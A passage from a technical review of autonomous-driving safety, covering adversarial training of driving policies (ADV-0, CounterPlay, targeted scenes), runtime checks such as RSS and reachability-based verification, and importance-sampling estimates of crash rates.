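| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

The policies became better at ordinary driving as well as at resisting attacks. They also completed more of their routes, so they had not learned to freeze. The full method needed 41 per cent fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16 per cent. The evidence that solvability helps on its own is weaker. Requiring attacks to be solvable lowered crashes in ordinary traffic by 1.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. This is not surprising, because only 4 per cent of CAT's attacks were unsolvable.

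The expert also knew exactly where every other vehicle would go. A driver without that knowledge may be unable to avoid an attack that the expert survived, so "solvable" is a looser standard than "avoidable" by a reference driver. The test scenes were new, but Mei and colleagues do not report a second round of attack like the one that defeated the retrained runner.

### How strong the opponent should be

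CAT generates attacks meant only to cause collisions. ADV-0 generates attacks meant to lower the car's total reward, including its reward for progress, so the car also trains against attacks that make it stall at a junction or leave its route.

ADV-0 does not always use the worst attack it finds. If J_k is the car's estimated total reward under attack k, the training program chooses that attack with a probability proportional to

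exp(−J_k / τ)

The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the program prefers the worst attack. If one attack would leave the car with 0.1 points less than another, the program chooses it about 2.7 times as often at τ = 0.1, but only slightly more often at τ = 5. The policy learned best at τ = 0.1. It learned less well at temperatures near zero, when the program nearly always used the worst attack, probably because the attacker overwhelmed the policy early in training. This fits the calculation about waiting. The policy also learned less well at τ = 5, where the attacks were close to random variation.

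As the policy improves, the original forecasting network proposes fewer paths that trouble it, so ADV-0 keeps retraining the network. It compares pairs of proposed paths, labels the one that would hurt the current policy more, and makes such paths more likely. To save time, it estimates the harm by laying each path over the car's recent paths instead of running the simulator. The car therefore trained against slightly weaker attacks than the network could have supplied. In a check with 12,800 simulated runs, the car's average reward was 29.9 under attacks selected by this estimate, compared with 27.6 when the simulator made the selection.

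The table shows how often the trained policies crashed in different kinds of traffic. Each figure averages results from six learning algorithms, with five training runs per algorithm. SAGE is another published attack generator, and the heuristic attacks come from a simpler method.

| Trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
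| Recordings only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT's attacks | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every column and withstood CAT's attacks better than policies trained on those attacks. The training did not make ordinary driving worse, and in recorded traffic these policies completed 74 per cent of their routes, compared with 69 per cent for policies trained on recordings alone. In a set of unusually dangerous recorded scenes with reactive traffic, they had near misses in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent.

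Still, a policy that crashes in one ordinary scene out of six is far from fit for the road, and a weak driver is easier to improve than a good one. The tests with CAT, SAGE and the heuristic attacks show that the benefit extends beyond the attacks used in training. But they are easier than the test that the runner failed, because none of these generators had been trained for millions of steps to beat the finished policy. The closest test in ADV-0 compares its own generator before and after retraining. The retrained generator lowered average reward by a further 2.5 per cent for ADV-0's policies and 4.9 per cent for policies trained without that generator.

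*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also applies the method to two existing planners that learned from human driving. The crash rate fell from 36 to 26 per cent for one and from 40 to 31 per cent for the other, with some loss of efficiency.

### Fifty scenes aimed at one planner

The policies trained with ADV-0 drove in a simple simulator. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) studied SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that drive from camera images. They first examined why the planners crashed in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the car's way. The planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96 per cent of the collisions, so the fault was in planning, as one would expect if road users act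 on the scene rather than on the sensors.

Seyam and colleagues copied the part of the planner's network that plans the path and attached a small adapter, which feeds it the true positions of vehicles and lanes. They could then calculate directly how a change in the attacker's steering or acceleration would affect the planner's path. A search against the complete planner would have required new video for every attempt, at about 1.4 GPU-hours per scene, but with the copy they made video only for the final scenes. For 50 scenes per planner, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and the video about 70.

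For each attack, the researchers calculated an escape path and used it as the correct answer in training, so the planners here learned from examples, without a reward. They discarded the 15 per cent of attacks for which no path could clear the attacker by 4 metres after a reaction delay of 1 second. The delay makes this filter more realistic than Mei and colleagues' expert, although the calculation still uses the attacker's whole path in advance.

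They retrained each planner on its 50 scenes mixed with ordinary recordings and compared the results with those from 50 scenes chosen in other ways. The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP.

| Scenes used for retraining | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
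| Vehicles passing close, not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

DiffusionDrive improved only about a third as much when it trained on scenes aimed at SparseDrive instead of at itself. Its weak point was vehicles cutting in, while SparseDrive also failed against oncoming and braking vehicles. A shared library of dangerous scenes would therefore help some cars much less than others. Better escape paths account for part of the targeted scenes' advantage over scripted ones, but most of it came from the attacks themselves. When Seyam and colleagues added their escape paths to the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 per cent.

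These results can't rule out that the planners became too cautious. When DiffusionDrive was trained to brake as hard as possible in the scripted scenes, it collided in 33.1 per cent of runs, close to the 30.8 per cent when it was trained on calculated escapes. With one attacker and no cross traffic, stopping is usually safe in NeuroNCAP, so the simulator hardly penalises a car that stops too readily. On ordinary recordings, collision rates stayed about the same, and the distance between the planned paths and the human driver's grew by about 10 per cent for SparseDrive and 1 per cent for DiffusionDrive. But that test only compares planned paths with recorded ones, without the car driving, so it would not reveal a car that gets stuck.

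NeuroNCAP's vehicles were new to both planners, and its images were made with a different method from the training videos. Seyam and colleagues do not report a new search against the retrained planners. The copied planner missed about half of DiffusionDrive's real collisions in ordinary recordings, so an attacker working with the real planner might find failures that the 50 scenes did not cover. None of the scenes included a hostile pedestrian.

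### What ordinary driving loses

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of how much training against hostile road users worsens ordinary driving. They started with Plan-R1, a planner that works with a learned model of how surrounding traffic will move. They added a label to this traffic model so that it could drive one or two chosen vehicles as attackers and the rest normally.

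With two attackers, the training program has to work out which of them did the damage. Nie and colleagues ran each scene again with one attacker behaving normally:

contribution of attacker i = car's score without attacker i − car's score with both

They combined this with the damage the two attackers did together, because a vehicle that only blocks an escape route may be harmless alone. Another network selected the scenes in which a second attacker was worth adding.

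They then froze the attackers and retrained the planner against them once. The training measured *regret*, or how much worse the planner did than the original Plan-R1 under the same attack. A scene that defeats both planners adds little regret, so it does not count as a new fault. Two separate penalties applied in normal traffic, one when the planner drove worse than Plan-R1 and another when its choices differed too much from Plan-R1's.

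The table shows scores out of 100 on nuPlan, in ordinary tests without attackers.

| Planner | Hard scenes, replayed traffic | Random scenes, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original Plan-R1 | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Retrained, full method | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Retrained without the protection for normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |
| Planner and attackers updated in alternation | 78.30 | 89.30 |

With the protection for normal driving, the planner improved on both the hard scenes and the random ones. Removing the protection barely raised its score on the hard scenes and lowered its score on the random scenes to below the original planner's. Developers therefore seem able to avoid most of the damage to normal driving, but only if they measure normal driving during training and penalise any decline.

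However, the retrained planner became somewhat more cautious, which the combined overall scores do not show. In another test, on hard scenes with normally behaving simulated traffic, its collision-avoidance score rose from 89.2 to 93.4, while its progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6. That may be a good tradeoff on hard scenes, but it is also what one would expect from a policy that has begun to wait more often.

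When the attackers joined these scenes, the original planner lost 4.15 points and the retrained one lost 3.14. Retraining therefore removed only about a quarter of the attackers' effect, even though the planner had trained against this kind of attacker. The main experiments do not include a new adversary trained against the retrained planner.

Alternating updates between the driving policy and the attacker, as in the min-max objective, did worse than a single round, took more than twice the computing time, and failed in one run in three. Alternation can work, since ADV-0 benefited from continued updates, but its attacker chose among plausible traffic paths and stayed close to a model of recorded driving. Without such limits, two large networks may keep adjusting to each other's changes without converging.

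### Self-play without an enemy

Self-play needs no dedicated adversary. Gigaflow's policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation among copies of itself. Each copy had its own random weights for goals such as safety and comfort, so some drove cautiously and others assertively. Because no copy was rewarded when another crashed, the policy never faced a situation where waiting was the only safe choice.

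Training against more varied opponents can't correct mistakes in the reward, such as the ones Sisask and colleagues found at traffic lights and stop signs.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, made some of the copies troublesome. In each run, half the vehicles were "probing" agents. Besides the usual reward for driving, they earned a bonus for making their three nearest neighbours less certain:

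bonus = ⅓ · [ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ + ΔU₃]

ΔU is the change in a neighbour's uncertainty since the previous step. The training program measured uncertainty by running the neighbour's network five times, each time with different randomly chosen parts switched off, and checking how much the outputs differed. Rewarding the change keeps a probing agent from earning the bonus just by driving up to a vehicle that is already uncertain. The bonus was absent for the first half of training, so every vehicle learned to drive normally first.

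Unlike Behzadan and Munir's ramming agent, a probing agent still tries to finish its own trip without crashing. It resembles a person who enjoys confusing a robotaxi but does not want to be hit.

On scenes from Waymo's recordings, the share of vehicles that reached their goal without a collision rose from 99.29 per cent with plain self-play to 99.41 per cent with probing. The gain was larger on recordings from other sources, which neither policy had trained on. There the share rose from 97.97 to 99.12 per cent on nuPlan and from 78.03 to 82.39 per cent on Argoverse 2.

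Collisions on Waymo's scenes rose as well, from 1.92 to 2.25 per cent. Marvi and colleagues argue that the extra collisions came from active but failed attempts to reach the goal, and that an overly cautious car would avoid collisions by not moving. This is hard to check from their figures. If 99.41 per cent of vehicles reached the goal without a collision, at most 0.59 per cent can have collided, so the collision rate must be calculated on some other basis.

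Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to weakness. In their tests, the most uncertain tenth of vehicles failed almost 15 times as often as the least uncertain tenth, so the measure is useful for finding difficult situations. But Gleave and colleagues' robots rarely lost to opponents whose behaviour was merely strange, so a probing agent may receive its bonus for odd but harmless behaviour.

### Drivers that never take their turn

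Freezing also occurs without adversarial training. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most of the remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or gets stuck facing another vehicle that is also waiting. Further self-play mostly repeats these failures, because the policy already handles common situations well and, by the time the car is stuck, a different action is often too late to help.

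CounterPlay goes back to an earlier moment and tries again. The policy continually estimates how much reward it can still expect, and the training program uses these estimates to decide how far back to go:

threshold = V_max − ρ · (V_max − V_fail)

V_max is the highest estimate in a period before the failure, V_fail is the estimate at the failure, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimate fell from 10 to 2 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 6, and the program restarts from the last stored moment at which the estimate was at least 6. At that moment the car could probably still have avoided the failure.

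From there, the same policy retries the scene in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react. The program accepts a retry only if the car completes its trip without causing any other vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so sooner than it otherwise would have. It then repeats the best retry with new random numbers to rule out luck. If the retry succeeds again, the policy learns to drive that way in its normal style.

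This check protects the other vehicles from crashes but not from hard braking, so a retry can succeed by forcing someone else to give way. A little more assertiveness is often reasonable among other drivers, but it would be dangerous if the car applied it to pedestrians.

Wei and colleagues tested the result on BehaviorBench, which puts the same driving policy into eight kinds of traffic, including vehicles that follow a simple formula, replayed recordings, and cautious, normal and aggressive versions of a learned driver. CounterPlay had the best score in all eight, on both randomly chosen scenes and scenes with a lot of interaction. It resolved a substantial share of the timeouts after 1 billion further training steps, 1 per cent of the original 100 billion. More self-play and switching the car to a more aggressive style each gave a worse balance between finishing trips and avoiding crashes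 than CounterPlay did.

The eight kinds of traffic are fixed before the test begins, so they show whether a policy copes with different sorts of driver, but not whether it copes with one who notices that the car hesitates in a certain position and exploits this.

### Whether variety can replace an adversary

The best evidence that varied training helps comes from Lim and Soh's robot, which stopped freezing once it had trained with a human who wandered over more of the map. But the task was small enough that the human could cover most of the possible positions by chance, and traffic has far too many combinations for that.

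Training against varied opponents has worked less well for larger policies. The victim policies in Gleave and colleagues' study had trained against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, so they had met many styles of play, but most still lost to a new adversary more often than to a normal opponent. ADV-0's policies learned less when the attacks were close to random. When Seyam and colleagues held the number of scenes constant, training on attacks aimed at a particular planner reduced its collisions more than any alternative did.

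None of this work compares adversarial training with self-play on Gigaflow's scale. In the tests of ADV-0 and Mei and colleagues' method, the baselines were policies trained on recordings or on attacks from other generators, such as CAT. A policy trained with 100 billion steps of varied self-play may already cope with most of the attacks these methods generate.

A direct test would be to freeze such a policy, train a new adversary against it within the self-preservation limit, and count avoidable collisions and forced stops. Gleave and colleagues ran the equivalent test on robots, and each adversary needed less than 3 per cent as much training as its victim. CounterPlay started from a driving policy trained for 100 billion steps. If that policy were equally vulnerable, an adversary would need at most about 3 billion steps, three times as many as CounterPlay's own retraining. A company that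 had paid for the original 100 billion could easily afford this.

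## Safety checks that run while the car drives

Retraining makes a driving policy harder to defeat, but it can't guarantee that the next adversary will fail. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a check that each decision must pass before the car carries it out. If a decision fails, software simpler than the policy takes over and brakes or steers the car to safety.

This arrangement is older than learned driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when there is danger. *SafetyNet* (2021) applied rule-based checks for collisions and physical feasibility to the output of a planner that had learned from human driving, and ran the system on city streets. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a filter checks each of the learned model's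 commands against the traffic rules and the objects and lidar points in the car's path, and can override the model by braking or limiting the car's speed.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, expects practical end-to-end cars to need checks of this kind, because the public evidence for their safety consists mainly of benchmark scores. A check can offer stronger evidence because it needs only limits on what other people can do, rather than a prediction of what they will do.

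### Where a road user could be in two seconds

The woman by the van can only accelerate so fast, so there is a limited area in which she could be one second from now, and a larger one for two seconds. The *reachable set* R(t) contains every state, such as a position and speed, that a road user could be in at time t:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, u(s) in U for all s from 0 to t }

X₀ is the set of possible starting states, which allows for measurement error. U is the set of accelerations and steering movements that the developer assumes are possible. The ground that the road user's body could cover in any of these states is the occupancy, O(t). A planned path passes the check if

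O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t until the path ends

which means that the car and the other road users cannot be in the same place at the same time. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this kind of check in test drives with an automated car.

The check can catch faults caused by a wrong prediction. In Song and colleagues' tests, for example, Autoware hit a parked police car. The police car's reachable set would have included staying where it was, so Autoware's path would have failed the check.

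Reachable sets grow quickly. A vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² may be 4 metres further ahead after one second than it would be at constant speed, and 36 metres further ahead after three. If the check extended far enough into the future, the sets would cover the whole road and no path would pass it.

### A following distance with a proof

For one car behind another, the reachable positions reduce to a single distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived it as part of Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS):

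d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The formula describes a bad case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes while the car behind is accelerating. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

- v_r · ρ is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed, v_r, during its response time, ρ.
- ½ · a · ρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates at a during that time.
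- (v_r + a · ρ)² / 2b is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. It must brake at b or harder.
- v_f² / 2B is the distance the front car travels before it stops, from speed v_f, if it brakes at B, the hardest braking the developer assumes. The formula subtracts this because the front car's stopping point is that much further down the road.

Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s. Its response time is 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². The terms are

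10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 14.1 = 51.3 metres

Most of this distance comes from the car's own gentle braking. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would need only about 24 metres.

The table shows how the distance changes with the braking assumed for the car ahead. The right-hand column is for two cars on a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | 20 m/s behind 15 m/s | Both at 30 m/s |
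|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 46.6 m | 60.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 51.3 m | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 54.1 m | 90.4 m |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 135.4 m |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the formula treats that car as already stationary. In the slower example, this adds only 14 metres to the gap. On the motorway, it increases the gap from 2.6 to 4.5 seconds of driving, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, which is also the purpose of the standards on foreseeable behaviour.

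A short proof shows that the distance is sufficient. The rear car can hit the car ahead only after the gap has fallen below d_min. When the gap equals d_min, the rear car by definition still has room to respond and stop, even if the car ahead brakes at B. It therefore never hits the car ahead if it always brakes at b or harder once its response time has passed, and continues until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm this for travel along a lane. The paper also derived monitors that report when simulated driving departs from the model.

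The rule doesn't depend on how the driving policy works, so a filter can apply it to any policy. The filter calculates the highest acceleration the rule allows for each nearby road user and takes the lowest of these limits. If the policy's chosen acceleration is above that limit, the filter reduces it. This works because the rule never requires the car to speed up for one road user while braking for another.

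### Keeping a way out in reserve

Keeping a following distance is enough on a straight lane, but at a junction the car needs a complete path to safety. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe a check that ensures the car always has such a path ready. The check works with any planner, including a learned one.

The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, based on what other road users will probably do. The safety software keeps only the first part of this path and adds a *fail-safe* manoeuvre, such as stopping in the lane or swerving onto the shoulder. It then tests the combined path against everything other road users could do within the assumed limits. If the path passes, the car stores it and drives the first part while the software repeats the process with new measurements. If the software can't find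 a new safe path, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the last path that passed.

This solves much of the problem of growing reachable sets. The test only has to look ahead until the fail-safe manoeuvre ends, and the car rarely has to perform the manoeuvre, because most of the possible dangers have disappeared by the next measurement. In a recorded city scene, a pedestrian crossed on red about 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The fail-safe manoeuvre avoided her, and the calculation took 14 milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

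The software limits what it expects other road users to do by assuming that they follow traffic rules, such as not reversing in their lane and only changing into lanes that run in their own direction. When somebody breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that this person will obey it, but still assumes that everyone else will.

### A hundred and one failed checks

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) tested the method in 127 runs with a BMW on a fenced track, using a fixed obstacle and simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The car stayed safe even when its planner randomly ignored obstacles.

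Pek also applied the method to traffic recorded in and around Munich, with a planner that ignored all other traffic. The software stopped the car before a left turn across oncoming vehicles, braking at up to 6 m/s², and the car waited less than 2 seconds. In a scene with a jaywalker, the car averaged 6.36 m/s, compared with 6.09 m/s with a planner that took other people into account. In these scenes, the reckless planner made the ride less comfortable but not slower. But the recorded road users couldn't react to the car's sudden braking, whereas a real driver behind it would have to.

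Pek ran the check on recordings of a person driving through dense traffic to find out how often it would interfere with normal driving. On the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6 per cent) failed, and Pek examined each failure.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
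| Measurements were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The path calculation failed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were unnecessary. The longest would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds because another vehicle had turned into a car park that was not on the map. Better maps and rules would remove many of these cases. The study can't show how much the interventions would have delayed the car, because the check ran on a recording of a person driving and never controlled the car.

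In another study, 31 people in a driving simulator tried adaptive cruise control with and without the check. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five motorway scenes and rated comfort significantly higher in three. However, some of the benefit may come from the information the checked version received about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version did not take into account.

### Filtering the actions of a learned policy

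Reinforcement learning researchers often put the check directly between the policy and the car. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes two common ways to do this. *Masking* removes unsafe actions from the list before the policy chooses. *Projection* lets the policy choose freely and then replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

a_safe = the action in A_safe(s) that minimises ‖a − a_policy‖

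A_safe(s) is the set of actions that pass the check in state s. The survey found masking only in systems with a fixed list of actions, such as "change left" or "stay in lane". In one driving comparison it cites, the policy reached its goal less often with masking than with projection, possibly because few actions remain on a short list once the filter removes the unsafe ones.

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used masking on motorways in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, and trained and tested their policy on recorded traffic. Their filter removes any lane change that would enter space another vehicle could reach, according to *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025). If no safe action is left, adaptive cruise control takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably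 Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends this approach to junctions. Wang and Althoff turn the policy's action into a path and check it together with a fail-safe manoeuvre, much as Pek does.

Some filters do not allow for the worst case. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) predicts that other road users will keep a constant speed or take their most probable action. The paper acknowledges that this ignores many cases that could arise "in an adversarial setting".

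Allowing for the worst case delays the car, especially when information arrives late. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested a filter, called a shield in the paper, in CARLA with two cars approaching a junction without signals. The shield had to prevent a collision however the other car braked or accelerated. As the delay in observing that car increased in half-second steps, the shield intervened earlier and for longer, even when the other car did nothing dangerous.

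Two studies from 2026 try to reduce this drawback. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* makes the filter stricter when the learned policy is less confident. In preliminary tests on F1TENTH, a platform for small racing cars, it matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in conditions the system was designed for. In other conditions, it was as safe as the strictest fixed filter. But low confidence may be a poor warning of an attack. Similarly, in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, unusual network activity did little to distinguish winning opponents from harmless ones. A policy could also be confident but wrong, and the filter would then be at its most permissive.

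*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) adds a filter to finished cruise-control policies and adjusts its caution to the size of its prediction errors. Over 27,000 steps, the policy and filter together took about 2 milliseconds per step on average, so computing time need not be an obstacle. However, the paper does not claim that the filter's emergency-braking fallback preserves safety, so the filter lacks the verified fallback that the Simplex design depends on.

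### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the car will not cause a collision if its perception is right to within the stated errors, other road users stay within the assumed limits, and the car brakes and steers as well as the calculation assumes. A value of b that holds on dry asphalt may be too high on ice. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that simulations often leave out errors in braking and steering, and therefore overestimate safety margins.

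*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this property *legal safety* because it holds for anything other road users do within traffic rules. "You're 100 percent safe against legal safety," Pek told Inverse. Inverse noted that the method does not protect against malicious driving, such as deliberately driving into traffic. The method also does not guarantee that nobody will hit the car or that the car will reach its destination.

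When these conditions hold, the guarantee applies to any policy, including one that an adversary has learned to confuse. To make the car crash, the adversary has to make at least one of the conditions fail.

### A pedestrian the sensors cannot detect

The woman behind the van is the hardest case for perception, because every sensor reading is correct and none of them includes her. Under RSS, the car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly step into its path. If she steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the car must brake, but with the values from the worked example it needs about 24 metres to stop. The car hits and injures her, but under RSS it is not responsible, so the collision does not violate the guarantee.

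A developer can drop this assumption, but the car must then drive more slowly. With the same values, a car that must be able to stop for anyone who appears 12 metres ahead can drive at no more than about 26 km/h. If people could appear 5 metres ahead, the limit would be about 14 km/h. Faster responses and harder braking would raise both limits.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) includes possible hidden road users in the prediction, but only their "acceptable" behaviour. The prediction therefore covers the woman only if the rules in the software allow her to step out.

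### A driver who brakes too hard

If the self-driving car follows at exactly 51.3 metres and the driver ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the gap is 2.8 metres too short. If the self-driving car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², as the formula allows, it hits the other car at about 17 km/h. Braking at 4.3 m/s² would avoid the collision. Small breaches of the braking assumption are therefore often harmless, provided the self-driving car brakes as hard as it can in an emergency rather than as gently as the formula allows.

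Limits for pedestrians leave less room for error. Pek and colleagues assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a pedestrian starting from a standstill covers about half a metre in 1.25 seconds, while someone who quickly reaches 3 m/s covers several times that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 2 m/s² in their examples, which gives about 1.6 metres in the same time.

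A car that expects someone to follow a rule until they break it may react too late. Pek's software normally assumes that pedestrians won't cross in front of a passing car. In the jaywalking scene, Pek removed this assumption by hand while the man was still on the pavement looking at his phone, and suggested that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. The safety guarantee would then depend on that module recognising in time who is about to break the rules.

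### Someone who wants the car to brake

A person who knows the rules can trigger the check without breaking any of its assumptions. In the earlier motorway example, a driver at 20 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead of the car. A simple filter that enforces the following distance would wait half a second and then brake at 4 m/s² for about 2.4 seconds, slowing the car from 90 to 56 km/h, when braking at 0.9 m/s² would have been enough. After a reckless cut-in, the full RSS rules allow a gentler manoeuvre, as long as it avoids a collision and restores a safe distance by the time it ends.

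Pedestrians can do the same at even less risk. On residential streets, where RSS gives pedestrians priority, a car must allow for a running person continuing into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the necessary distance at roughly 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, although their stated values give only about 5 metres. Either way, a person can make the car brake by jogging towards the kerb, then stop before entering the road.

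The check does nothing to end a forced stop either. Under RSS, a stationary car must not start moving while the distance is unsafe, so the car would keep passing the check for as long as it waited.

Developers therefore need to search for failures with the policy and the safety check running together, and to reward the adversary for causing hard braking and forced stops as well as collisions. Otherwise the check may prevent the crashes the search is meant to find, and developers may never learn how easily somebody can stop the car.

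## Estimating the risk and arguing that it is acceptable

A search may make a car crash 30 times in a day of simulation. We can't tell from that count how often the car would crash on the road, because the search makes dangerous behaviour far more common than it really is. To argue that a car is safe enough, a developer has to convert test failures into a rate, such as crashes per million kilometres, and this works much better for ordinary traffic than for hostile people.

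### From test crashes to a crash rate

Suppose drivers cut in dangerously close at one in every 100,000 opportunities, and the developer's simulator raises this to one in 100. The behaviour is now 1,000 times too common, so each crash it provokes should count as only a thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes 30 times in 10,000 test kilometres, the estimate is

30 × 0.001 / 10,000 km = 0.000003 per km, or 3 crashes per million km

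Without the correction, it would be 3,000 per million.

Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. The weight of a run with several altered decisions is a product:

W = [p(a₁ | s₁) / q(a₁ | s₁)] · … · [p(aₙ | sₙ) / q(aₙ | sₙ)]

Here p is the probability of a movement in ordinary traffic and q is its probability in the test. The developer adds up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash and divides the sum by the total distance.

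With equal weights, 30 crashes are enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. A car that crashes 3 times per million kilometres in ordinary traffic would have to drive about 10 million kilometres there to have 30 crashes, compared with 10,000 using the method.

Importance sampling works badly if the test changes too many decisions. A run with 100 altered decisions has a weight of about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9, and almost 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1. A few runs with huge weights can then determine the estimate.

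### Altering one manoeuvre in sixty

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this problem by leaving most of the traffic alone. They built a simulated motorway from recordings of drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan. At each step, their program scored every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle:

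criticality = probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic × probability that it leads to a crash

The program changed the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time, the one with the highest total score, and only when a crash was possible. This affected about one in 60 manoeuvres near the tested car. Feng and colleagues assumed that testers would not know exactly how a car behaves, so they estimated the chance of a crash with simple stand-in models of the car. The program still let the chosen vehicle behave normally some of the time, to limit the effect of errors in those models.

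In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-built scoring of manoeuvres with a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because dangerous moments are so rare in traffic, so the researchers trained the network only on steps at which a crash was possible. This removed more than 99 per cent of the steps.

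The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, simulated motorway, formula-driven car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, simulated motorway, car trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, simulated two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
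| 2023, simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The speed-up depends on the test settings as well as the car. When Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 tests ten times with different amounts of normal behaviour, the average speed-up for the second car ranged from about 15,000 to 62,000 times.

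The number of crashes alone is also a poor guide to the precision of a risk estimate. On the two-lane motorway, altering the traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the testing needed by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes were weighted unevenly, so it took roughly 290 of them to reach the precision that 30 equally weighted ones would have given.

### A real car among virtual vehicles

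For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. The car drove on a real track, but the other vehicles existed only in a traffic simulator synchronized with the car. Collisions therefore could not hurt anybody, but whether they happened still depended on the car's real brakes and steering.

The speed-up on the test tracks is less certain than in simulation. The figure of 25 million runs in ordinary traffic must be a calculation from the estimated crash rate, because nobody drove that many runs on a track. In the simulated motorway test, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic and could check that both methods gave the same crash rate.

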